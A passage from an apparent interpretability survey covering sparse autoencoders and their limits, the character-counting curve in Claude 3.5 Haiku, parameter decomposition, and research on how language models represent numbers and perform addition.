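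Each half of this objective has a trivial solution. The model's own neurons rebuild every activation perfectly, though not sparsely. A dictionary with one entry for every activation in the data is perfectly sparse and accurate, but we learn nothing from it. Researchers hope that a dictionary between these extremes will contain the features the model uses.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues found that many dictionary entries were much easier to interpret than neurons. By 2024, researchers had scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, using dictionaries with millions of entries. Some hoped to list every feature of a model and check the list for dangerous ones. But Bricken and colleagues had already found that one entry could become several in a larger dictionary, which they called *feature splitting*. An entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, became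 three, for letters, digits and encoded text, and it wasn't clear which dictionary had the right number.

### What the reconstruction loses

When researchers put â in place of a to test a dictionary, they often report the result as *loss recovered*:

(loss without the layer − loss with â) / (loss without the layer − normal loss)

A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual next token. "Without the layer" usually means researchers set the whole activation to zero, which in the residual stream erases everything the model has computed so far.

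Suppose the loss is normally 2, rises to 3 with the reconstruction, and rises to 13 with zeros. The loss recovered is (13 − 3)/(13 − 2), or 91%, even though the typical probability of the right token falls from 14% to 5% with the reconstruction. The score is high mainly because the reconstruction is compared with a loss of 13, which is worse than guessing at random among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens.

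A fairer baseline replaces each activation with the average activation rather than with zeros. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports results against both baselines for eight dictionaries trained on one layer of GPT-2. The smallest, with 768 entries, recovered 91.5% of the loss against zeros and 87.6% against the average. The largest, with 98,304 entries, recovered 98.0% and 97.0%.

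Even the fairer percentage understates how much a small rise in loss matters. Language models improve slowly with more training, so a small rise can undo the gains from most of it. By this measure, OpenAI's 2024 dictionary for GPT-4, with 16 million entries, was among the better ones, and inserting it reduced GPT-4 to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The conversion from loss to computing power is rough because it depends on a curve that is hard to fit. It also applies to a single dictionary at a single layer. Tracing a computation through several layers requires inserting several dictionaries, and their errors can add up.

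The missing part evidently includes something specific that the model represents, not just noise. Leask and colleagues found an entry for the phrase "make sure" in their dictionary of 1,536 entries, but nothing similar in the one with 768. When that entry was active, the smaller dictionary's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

### Training the dictionary twice

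If the model has one dictionary and the method finds it, repeating the method should give the same result. Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) trained two autoencoders on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both had 32,768 entries and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed.

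The order of entries in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose paired entries across dictionaries with an algorithm that maximizes total similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

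Only 42% of the entries were shared. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the entries in a typical one had no match in the other eight. Two runs on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, each with a dictionary of 131,000 entries, shared 30% of their entries.

Many of the unshared entries had poor explanations, but some were interpretable, so we can't dismiss them all as failures of training. One entry, which had no counterpart in the other run, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted fairly well where it would be active. Larger dictionaries overlapped less between runs, so the runs weren't converging on a complete list as the dictionaries grew. Paulo and Belrose conclude that we should treat a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations, not as the list of features a model truly uses.

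A larger experiment from June 2026 makes the disagreement look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with a dictionary of 16,384 entries. On average, an entry in one dictionary had a similar decoder direction in about 75% of the other 95. About half of the entries were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the dictionaries, and a tenth were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used other models, mostly larger dictionaries and a stricter test that included the encoder.

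Removing some of the stable entries also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The four-to-one ratio roughly makes up for the unstable entries being active less often. Unstable entries tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while stable ones responded more often to phrases and grammatical roles.

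Stability depends heavily on the kind of autoencoder, however:

| Autoencoder | Average entries active | Variance explained | Stable entries | Unstable entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

All these dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model. The most reproducible one leaves out the most, so researchers can't treat it as the model's own just because it is stable. Longer training doesn't make the TopK dictionary fully stable either, as its unstable share levelled off at about 8% with 10 billion tokens.

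Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any entries were stable, although automatic explanations of the entries could still score highly. Unlike a high explanation score, stability therefore detects something the model learned in training.

In each dictionary, the unstable entries occupied roughly the same region of activation space, which had fewer effective dimensions than the region of the stable entries. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders find the same region but divide it differently. They tested this on artificial 32-dimensional activations made from 80 features in general directions and 20 in a single plane. Autoencoders found the 80 nearly every time, but an entry for one of the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding features into a small subspace is enough to cause instability,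 but not that it causes all the instability in GPT-2.

### Larger dictionaries and smaller parts

Leask and colleagues asked whether dictionaries find *canonical* units, meaning units that are unique, complete and impossible to split further. To test completeness, they moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some replaced entries the smaller dictionary already had. Others, like the one for "make sure", added information and lowered the error, which shows that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

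Large dictionaries can also combine features that a model represents separately. Imagine a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". One with nine entries can have an entry for each combination, so a blue square needs only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-entry dictionary, even if the model represents colour and shape separately. This matters for whether the model has an internal language, because a dictionary can make reusable parts look like a list of memorized combinations.

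Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary. This autoencoder had 2,304 entries and used about four for each direction. It represented the direction for Albert Einstein as a sum of entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of such parts, a language model chose the right dictionary entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the entries of smaller dictionaries trained directly on the activations.

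So the entries of a large dictionary aren't the smallest possible parts. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and an entry can be divisible even if the model always uses it whole. Splitting "Einstein" into "scientist" and "German" doesn't tell us which of the three directions the later layers use.

### Animals and attributes

They could read all three. Interpretability researchers have discussed a counterexample in which a model uses two sets of features that no single dictionary can contain.

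Suppose a model represents each of 1,000 animals with a direction fᵢ, and all these directions lie in a space of only 50 dimensions, spanned by directions uⱼ for attributes such as size, furriness and tail length. Some of the model's circuits read the animal directions, for instance to look up a fact about elephants. Others read the attribute directions, perhaps to infer that a furry animal in the room might trouble someone with allergies. The circuit that reads size may also apply to houses and economies.

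Within this space, either set describes the activation a completely:

a = c₁f₁ + … + c₁₀₀₀f₁₀₀₀

a = g₁u₁ + … + g₅₀u₅₀

If one dictionary contains both sets, with the strengths the circuits read, the sum is 2a, twice what it should be. Halving all the strengths corrects the sum, but they no longer match what the circuits read. For example, with just two attributes, a bear might be 0.7 of "large" plus 0.7 of "furry". The combined dictionary would describe it as 0.5 of "bear", 0.35 of "large" and 0.35 of "furry". A circuit that reads only "bear" would then seem to get half its input from the bear entry and half from the two attributes.

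Choosing one set doesn't help, because some circuits then need many connections. A circuit that reads size has up to 1,000 connections in a diagram that uses only animals, and a circuit that reads elephants has 50 in a diagram that uses only attributes. Every feature is still a single direction, and each circuit can read the feature it needs with a simple projection. The example therefore fits the linear representation hypothesis as people usually state it, and contradicts only the further assumption that the features add up to the activation.

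One might object that only the attributes are basic. An elephant here is just a combination of attributes, so the model can't represent an elephant with arbitrary attributes, such as a tiny, pink, furry elephant without a trunk. It also couldn't tell an elephant from a rabbit with exactly the same attributes. On this view, "elephant" is a combination like "blue square", and a good dictionary should break it up.

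The reply is that "elephant" is a special direction because a circuit reads it. We could also call neurons basic, since every direction is a combination of them, but we gave up on describing models in terms of neurons because the descriptions were unreadable. The model is also less limited than the objection suggests. In 50 dimensions, two unrelated directions have a dot product of around 0.14, so the model can add "tiny" to "elephant" and still read both with some interference. It can't add arbitrarily many attributes, but superposition already imposes a limit like that.

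The objection is correct that only the attributes can vary freely. But the reply seems stronger for someone who wants to know what the model computes, because they need the variables its circuits use. The example shows that a layer can have definite features and still have no single dictionary. It is a thought experiment, though, and how often real models work like this is an open question.

### A count that lies on a curve

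Text in old emails and source code often has a fixed line width, and language models learn to break lines at the right place. This is hard because a model receives text as tokens, without their lengths in characters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does it. In their main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten characters, including its space and full stop, but only eight remain, so the model should start a new line.

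A linear probe predicted the number of characters in the line so far almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), even though the model does not store the count along one direction. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay on a twisting curve, with six dimensions needed to capture 95% of its variance. In three of these dimensions, the curve looks like a helix, a shape that language models also use for numbers in arithmetic.

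The curve is a compromise between giving each count its own dimension, which would take 150 dimensions, and placing all the counts on a single line, which would need very long vectors to keep 149 and 150 distinguishable. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart with vectors of roughly constant length.

Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses the curve. Deleting the six dimensions worsened predictions mainly where the next token should be a line break. Replacing the average activation for a count of 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

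To compare the count with the line width, the model uses a second curve, for widths. A simplified version on a circle shows the method. Put count i at angle wi and width k at angle wk, then rotate the count by a small extra angle we. The dot product of the two points is

cos(w(i + e − k))

This is largest when i + e = k, meaning e characters remain. An attention head can do the rotation with its query and key matrices, and then attends strongly to the previous line break when the end of the current line is near. The same head works for any width. If count and width each lay on a straight line, the dot product would be proportional to i·k, which grows with both numbers and has no peak at the boundary.

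The output of a single head isn't enough to determine how many characters are left on the line, because it can be about the same with 5 left as with 17. The model determines the number by combining several heads with different offsets. Later layers represent the characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a flat boundary separates the cases in which the word fits from those in which it doesn't. To count the characters already on the line, several heads multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by an average length of about four characters, then correct for longer or shorter tokens.

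This is a strategy as well as a representation. The model estimates the count, subtracts it from the width, and compares the result with the length of the next word. The intermediate results appear in sequence and change under intervention, as they must if the model uses this strategy.

### Why a dictionary breaks up the curve

In a dictionary of 10 million entries, ten responded to the character count. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. Each response rises and falls smoothly, much like that of cells in a mouse's brain that fire when the animal is in a particular place. Usually two entries are active at once, and their relative strengths indicate where the count falls between them. The ten entries rebuild the curve with only slight kinks, so they lose little information. But they replace one variable with ten, and one rotation with many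 connections between entries for counts and entries for widths. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax".

An autoencoder's sparsity penalty favours dividing a curve into stretches, with a dictionary entry for each, even if the model treats the curve as a whole. Six entries that span the space could describe a curve in six dimensions, but most points on the curve would then need most of those entries. If each entry covers a stretch of the curve, two are enough for each point.

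In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested how sparse autoencoders represent other continuous variables, such as temperature, colour and years, in Llama 3.1 8B. None of the five kinds they trained compactly represented the curves these variables form. Reconstructions kept improving as they added entries, well beyond the number of dimensions each curve occupies. The entries overlapped and partly repeated each other instead of neatly spanning the space or cleanly dividing the curve, which Bhalla and colleagues call *dilution*. Among the entries for years, some depended on the last digit, so they were active every ten years, and others indicated the decade.

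Tiling may also explain why different training runs produce different dictionaries. We can cover a clock face with entries centred on 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, or on 2, 6 and 10. Both sets describe the same circle equally well, and an autoencoder might find either, even though no entry in one set has a close match in the other.

Researchers may be able to regroup entries that belong together. Grouping them by similar direction worked poorly, because entries for distant parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues had more success using statistics on which entries are active together and which exclude each other. Their method recovered the groups for temperature and colour, and also found one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They describe it as a workaround, because entries that respond to several variables make the groups less distinct.

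T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar curves and hill-shaped responses in several open models, so the counting result isn't peculiar to Claude. Gemma 2 9B put 78% of line breaks in the right place, Pythia 410M 64%, and the largest GPT-2 20%. Pythia 410M is several times smaller than that GPT-2, so training data probably matters more here than size. GPT-2 also had a less orderly curve. The automatic labels for the counting entries often sounded plausible but missed the entries' role in tracking position. T-Tech didn't intervene on these models, so the evidence that they use the curves is weaker than for Claude.

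### The strong feature hypothesis and the case for dictionaries

The hope of listing all of a model's features rests on what critics call the *strong feature hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, all features are directions (the strong linear representation hypothesis), and each direction has one meaning that people can understand. If both claims are true, a large enough dictionary completely describes the model.

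The claim about meaning is doubtful even before we examine a model, because concepts have no obvious smallest size. We can divide "dog" into breeds, and it isn't clear whether a model should have a feature for dogs, for greyhounds, or for both. Some variables may also have no meaning outside the computation. A loop counter, for example, tracks how many times a loop has run, and nobody could work out what it means from the program's inputs and outputs alone. Researchers who interpret dictionary entries by the texts that activate them would have trouble interpreting such a variable.

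A list of features also leaves much of a model's computation unexplained. Saying that a model recognizes Arabic with its "Arabic feature" doesn't tell us whether that feature detects the alphabet or the grammar. At some point the explanation has to end in a process that doesn't depend on a further representation. Critics of the hypothesis call this *tacit* representation, a term they borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. For example, when a chess program searches many moves ahead and prefers one, the reason may lie in the search as a whole rather than in any internal variable.

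There is plenty of evidence for the weaker claim that models represent many things as directions, and these criticisms don't refute it. The critics also don't show that any particular model's dictionary is missing important variables. But their arguments make it unsafe to infer that a model lacks a goal or a piece of knowledge because no one has found a dictionary entry for it.

The best defence of dictionaries is that they can be useful without being unique. Maps of the same country at different scales include different details, and we choose the one that suits the journey. Leask and colleagues similarly advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits the task. A dictionary can also be useful when it covers only part of the activation. The J-space, for example, contains only what can be built from a few directions tied to particular tokens.

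The counting study is good evidence for this defence. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and interventions without a dictionary and made little progress, because they were looking for the wrong variables. Dictionary entries led them to the count and the width, and only then could they find the curves. The dictionary described the mechanism badly, in many small pieces, so the study supports using dictionaries to generate hypotheses and other methods to test them.

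### Taking the weights apart instead

If different circuits read different directions, it may be better to find the circuits first. *Parameter decomposition* does this by splitting up a network's weights. It writes them as a sum of components,

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_m

and trains the components to meet three requirements, which *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) lists as faithfulness, minimality and simplicity. The components must add up to the original weights, the network should need only a few of them for any one input, and each should be simple.

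The absolute-value network from earlier illustrates this. Its input weights are 1 for the first unit and −1 for the second, and we can split them into the components (1, 0) and (0, −1). At x = 3, the second unit receives −3 and its ReLU returns 0. If we shrink or delete the second component, the unit receives something between −3 and 0, so the output is still 3. At x = −3, the same is true of the first component. Each nonzero input therefore needs exactly one component. We could instead split the weights into two copies of (0.5, −0.5), which also add up to the original weights, but then each nonzero input would need both.

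In recent versions each component has the form u·vᵀ, a matrix of rank one. Applied to an activation a, it gives

(v·a)·u

The component reads how far the activation a extends along v and writes the result along u. These directions are the features that the method infers. They don't have to sum to the activation, because the method only requires the components to sum to the weights. The same decomposition can therefore include one component that reads "elephant" and another that reads "size", which no sparse autoencoder could do with the strengths the circuits use.

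*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first method of this kind, which picks out the few components with the most influence on each output. The paper tested it on three toy models, including one with superposition and one that spreads a representation over several layers. The method took a lot of compute to run and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the fixed number of active components with a learned estimate of how much each one matters for a given input. The newer method tests these estimates by removing random amounts of the supposedly unimportant components, which shouldn't change the output. It recovered the known mechanisms of toy models better than the first method and worked on slightly larger networks.

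The newest version chooses the removals adversarially, searching for the combination most likely to expose a wrong estimate. Random removals can miss cases where two components look unimportant because each makes up for the loss of the other. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies this version to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The components were about as easy to interpret as transcoder entries and split less as their number grew. They could also be connected into readable diagrams of some of the model's behaviour.

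Less splitting is encouraging, because splitting was one of the main reasons to doubt that dictionaries reflect the model's own structure. But 67 million weights is far fewer than the billions in Llama 3.1 8B. The method also favours few active components, as autoencoders favour few active entries, and a single rank-one matrix can't represent a mechanism that rotates a curve in six dimensions. The 2026 work therefore clusters small components into larger ones, which again raises the question of where one part ends and the next begins. Repeating the decomposition from different random starts, as Paulo and Belrose did with dictionaries, would show how much of the result comes from the network.

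## Numbers and addition in language models: periodic functions or many heuristics

Numbers are a good test case for language models because the work on modular addition suggests which functions to look for. But the networks in that work learned only modular arithmetic, whereas a language model learns about numbers from dates, prices and page references. Ordinary sums also don't wrap around, so a model that adds 15 and 93 has to distinguish 108 from 8 and 98, which have the same last digit.

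### Rough size and exact remainder

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) were the first to report Fourier features in pretrained language models, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They trained GPT-2-XL further on questions like "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of new questions right. They then used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output matrix to its intermediate activations to show what the model would answer if it stopped there. Between layers 20 and 30, the answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one.

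When a single layer's output was translated into a score for each possible answer, the scores often rose and fell in waves across the numbers. For 15 + 93, one layer raised the scores of all even numbers, and another raised the scores of numbers ending in 8. Across the test questions, the strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Longer waves, with periods up to 520, raised the scores of numbers of roughly the right size.

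Picking out 108 takes both kinds of wave. A wave of period 10 gives 98, 108 and 118 the same score, and the peak of a long wave is too broad to separate 108 from 107. If the long waves limit the answer to between 104 and 112, and the short ones limit it to numbers ending in 8, only 108 is left. In this example, the five strongest waves added up to a curve with its peak at 108.

Zhou and colleagues also removed waves to see which ones the model needed. Removing the long waves from the attention layers made no difference, and neither did removing the short waves from the MLP layers, which process each token position separately. So the MLP layers mainly supply the size of the answer, and the attention layers mainly supply the remainder.

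The same architecture, trained on these sums from random weights, developed no Fourier features and was less accurate. With a pretrained model's number embeddings, it reached perfect test accuracy. The pretrained model therefore seems to learn Fourier features from ordinary text and reuse them for addition.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without training them further. They tested all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. Their proposal is that the activation for a number a is close to

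helix(a) = u·a + Σ_T [v_T·cos(2πa/T) + w_T·sin(2πa/T)], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where u, v_T and w_T are fixed vectors. With a single period, this formula describes a corkscrew, which moves along a line as it goes round. With four periods, each number has a position on four circles and one line. For example, 36 is six tenths of the way round the circle of period 10, a fifth of the way round the circle of period 5, and at the "even" point of the circle of period 2.

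This formula describes the activations with nine basis functions, one of which, sin(πa), is zero for every whole number a. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the vectors by reducing the activations to their 100 most important directions and fitting the formula with linear regression.

They then tested whether the model uses the helix. If it does, replacing the activation for 12 with helix(36) while the model computes 12 + 30 should raise the score for 66. The table gives the average rise in GPT-J at the best layer for each replacement, over 100 pairs of sums.

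| Replacement | Rise in the score |
|---|---|
| The real activation for the other number | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components (the directions of greatest variation) | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix did better than nine principal components, although those capture as much of the variation as any nine directions can. When the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting, the resulting helix had no effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. Deleting the helix from GPT-J's activations hurt addition about as much as deleting the whole activation. The helix was less complete on other tasks. It did no better than a polynomial on division by 5, and the principal components beat it on three of five other tasks.

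These periods come with caveats. A Fourier analysis of the numbers 0 to 359 showed a clear period of 2, but adding one more number made it disappear, probably because a list of odd length has no component with a period of exactly 2. The later interventions still supported a period of 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. GPT-J's activations also change abruptly at 100, so the helix for two-digit numbers may not extend to longer numbers.

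A model could also add without circles, because its activations contain a nearly straight line along which numbers are arranged. The researchers tried this with GPT-J's line, which fitted the numbers very well (R² = 0.997). For answers below 100, adding along the line was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. A small error in position is much more likely to give a wrong answer on a line with a hundred closely spaced points than on a circle with ten.

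Kantamneni and Tegmark claim that the models add with the Clock procedure, which rotates one number's circles by the other's angles. In GPT-J, a few attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. The researchers also modelled the inputs of the most important 1% of neurons, using waves in a, b and a + b with the four periods. Replacing the real inputs with these waves kept about 75% of the performance.

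The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't find the crucial step in Clock, the multiplication of coordinates. The helix for a + b shows that the model represents its answer in the same format as its inputs, but the Pizza procedure or a long list of rules could also produce a helix. The case for Clock is weakest in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. The helix for a + b had less effect there, and the researchers think this model likely uses a modified algorithm.

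### Neurons that act as rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion after studying GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They argue that these models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm.

To find the parts of the model that matter, the researchers first replaced the activation of one component at a time with its activation from a different problem and measured how the answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads and most of the MLP layers mattered. When the researchers set every other component to its average activation, the score of the right answer stayed at 96% of normal, on a scale where 0 is the score with every component at its average. In the middle and late MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

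Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activity, to the residual stream. Nikankin and colleagues therefore asked when each neuron is active and which answers its vector makes more likely. Their running example is 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron is active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to remainders, such as whether the first number is even, or to patterns in the digits.

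The rules give the answer only in combination, because their effects add up. Suppose one neuron adds a point to results between 150 and 180, another to results between 140 and 160, and a third to results ending in 8. Then 158 gets three points, while 148, 157 and 168 get two each.

To classify the neurons, the researchers wrote down types of rule and compared the problems that most activate each neuron with the problems each rule covers. They assigned a neuron to a rule if the overlap was above 60%. They could classify 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation this way. The 60% threshold is fairly loose, and the researchers chose the rule types themselves, so the figure doesn't mean that 91% of the neurons follow their rules exactly.

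The deletion experiments are better evidence. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems covered by that type's rule fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. They explain that accuracy didn't fall to zero because some neurons miss problems that their rule should cover, and because other rules still favour the right answer. In another experiment, they switched off neurons for each problem separately, choosing them from all the types that apply to it. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from types that don't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined once the model could do arithmetic well.

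The problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more applicable neurons, on average, than those it got right, so its errors don't show the gaps one might expect from a bag of rules. On the problems it got wrong, the neurons raised the score of the right answer slightly less. An imprecise general algorithm could also fail in this way, so these errors don't favour the heuristics explanation.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

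Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used an *attribution graph*, the method from *Circuit Tracing*, to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes a single sum. They replaced the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder that has 30 million features. For each prompt, they kept the original attention patterns and added error terms to correct for differences between the replacement layers' outputs and the original ones. They could then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They drew features as points and contributions as arrows, removed the weak parts of this graph, and grouped similar features by hand.

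A graph describes the copy, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers test it by intervening on the original model. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

To label the features for addition, they recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, the graph contained two parallel paths:

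| Rough path | Last-digit path |
|---|---|
| Add a number near 57 | Add a number ending in 9 |
| A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 |
| The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The answer is 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The rough path can be off by a few units without changing the answer, because the next candidates, 85 and 105, are further away. In this account, the model never carries a 1, because the rough size already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9 = 15.

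When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before and no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating descriptions in its training data, and learned to add in a different way. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence about its strategy.

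The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in texts that don't look like sums, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence for a reusable part, which an internal language must have. The graph for (4 + 5) × 3 suggests that such parts can also have different roles. The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, but other features detect that the expression isn't finished, and the model uses the 9 to get 27.

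### One algorithm or many rules

These findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to the inputs of neurons, before the nonlinearity, while Nikankin and colleagues fitted rules to their activity after it. One neuron can satisfy both descriptions. For example, take a neuron that receives a wave in the sum s = a + b:

ReLU(cos(2π(s − 5)/10) − 0.9)

If s ends in 5, the cosine is 1 and the output is 0.1. For any other last digit, the cosine is at most 0.81 (for 4 and 6), so the output is zero. The neuron takes a Fourier feature as input and implements the rule "the sum ends in 5". Nikankin and colleagues call the Fourier account partial rather than wrong, because many of their heuristics rely on such features.

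Researchers still disagree about how the model gets from waves in a and b to a wave in a + b. Clock uses the same multiplication for every pair of numbers, while a lookup table has a separate entry for each pair of digits. We could tell them apart by trying to delete the part of the model that responds specifically to the last digits 6 and 9. If the model uses a table, this should make it get the last digit of 36 + 59 wrong but not that of 37 + 58, which has the same answer. If it uses Clock, no part should be specific to 6 and 9.

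The 6 + 9 feature in Claude looks like an entry in a table, but the transcoder that produced it might have cut one smooth multiplication into many pieces, as the sparse dictionary did with the curve for character counts. Nikankin and colleagues deleted the model's own neurons, which avoids this problem. However, if a model spreads a single operation over many neurons, each neuron may still be most active on certain sums, and deleting it would reduce accuracy most on those sums.

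Errors are more useful for ruling out the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying. Missing a carry would make the answer ten too low, and only in sums that need a carry. Of GPT-J's wrong answers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the sums with answers ten too low were not significantly more likely to need a carry than the sums with other errors. We would expect these errors if the model gets the last digit right and the rough size slightly wrong, whether it uses rotations or rules.

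Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested five small models on 16,991 multiplication problems. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, its digit had the same parity as the correct one (both odd or both even) 92.7% of the time. Random guessing among the nine wrong digits would match parity 44.4% of the time. Carrying errors of one always change the digit's parity, so they can't explain most of these errors. The errors look more like those of a model that keeps the period of 2 but loses the period of 5.

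But a separate rule for odd and even numbers would have the same effect, so this result doesn't show whether the model uses one algorithm. Two other Qwen models showed a weaker version of the pattern, with 68% and 70%. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B showed none, but they got under 30% of the problems right and may often have been guessing. Bolton and colleagues haven't yet tested their explanation by intervening on the models.

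We have strong evidence that these models use periodic functions of numbers, and fairly good evidence that they work out the size and the last digit in parallel. Nobody has yet shown whether a general operation or a table produces the last digit.

### Do all models learn the same waves?

A basis is more informative if separately trained networks share it. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The same 63 frequencies were strongest in all eight. The researchers chose 63 because it was the largest number with perfect agreement, but the models agreed much less on other tokens.

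They also trained probes that read a number's value from sine waves. Most were over 90% accurate on numbers that weren't in their training data. A probe trained on one layer usually worked on the others too, except the first and last. Probes trained on arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary text, while those trained on ordinary text worked on both. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that use only bare sums.

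Štefánik and colleagues also took problems that a model got wrong and shifted its activations towards the wave pattern of the right answer. At the best layers and strengths, this corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and 42% in division. They conclude that precise waves make the models more accurate. But because the intervention supplies the right answer, it mainly shows that later layers can use an answer in this format, not that imprecise waves caused the errors.

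*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to infer less from shared frequencies. It reports peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system examined, including GloVe word vectors and even a plain count of how often each number appears in the training text. Round numbers are common, so the counts for 0 to 999 peak every ten places. But we can't tell a number's last digit from its count alone, because 7 is probably more common than 730, even though 730 ends in zero.

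They call shared peaks *spectral convergence*. *Geometric convergence* is stronger and requires that a linear probe can sort the numbers' embeddings by remainder. Ten points on a circle meet this condition because a straight line can separate each point from the rest.

A peak at period T means that the average embedding differs between remainders. To classify individual numbers, however, the differences between groups must be large compared with the spread within them. For a direction v, the relevant ratio is

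(vᵀS_B·v) / (vᵀS_W·v)

where S_B measures the spread between the group averages and S_W the spread within the groups. Suppose even numbers average 0 along some direction and odd numbers average 1. If the numbers in each group vary by about 0.1, we can separate the groups at 0.5. If they vary by about 100, we can do little better than guess, although the averages, and therefore the peak, are the same. Fu and colleagues prove that a linear probe can't beat chance without a peak, and that even an arbitrarily high peak doesn't guarantee success.

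This happens in trained networks too. The researchers trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, on the same 10 billion tokens of text. The LSTM had the higher peak at period 10, but a probe could read the last digit only from the transformer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 on the transformer and about 0 on the LSTM. After the researchers added residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass it, a probe could read the last digit from the LSTM too.

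They then trained the same transformer on altered text. The peaks survived every change, but the probe's score for the last digit did not:

| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers per sequence | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| One number per sequence | 45.0 |
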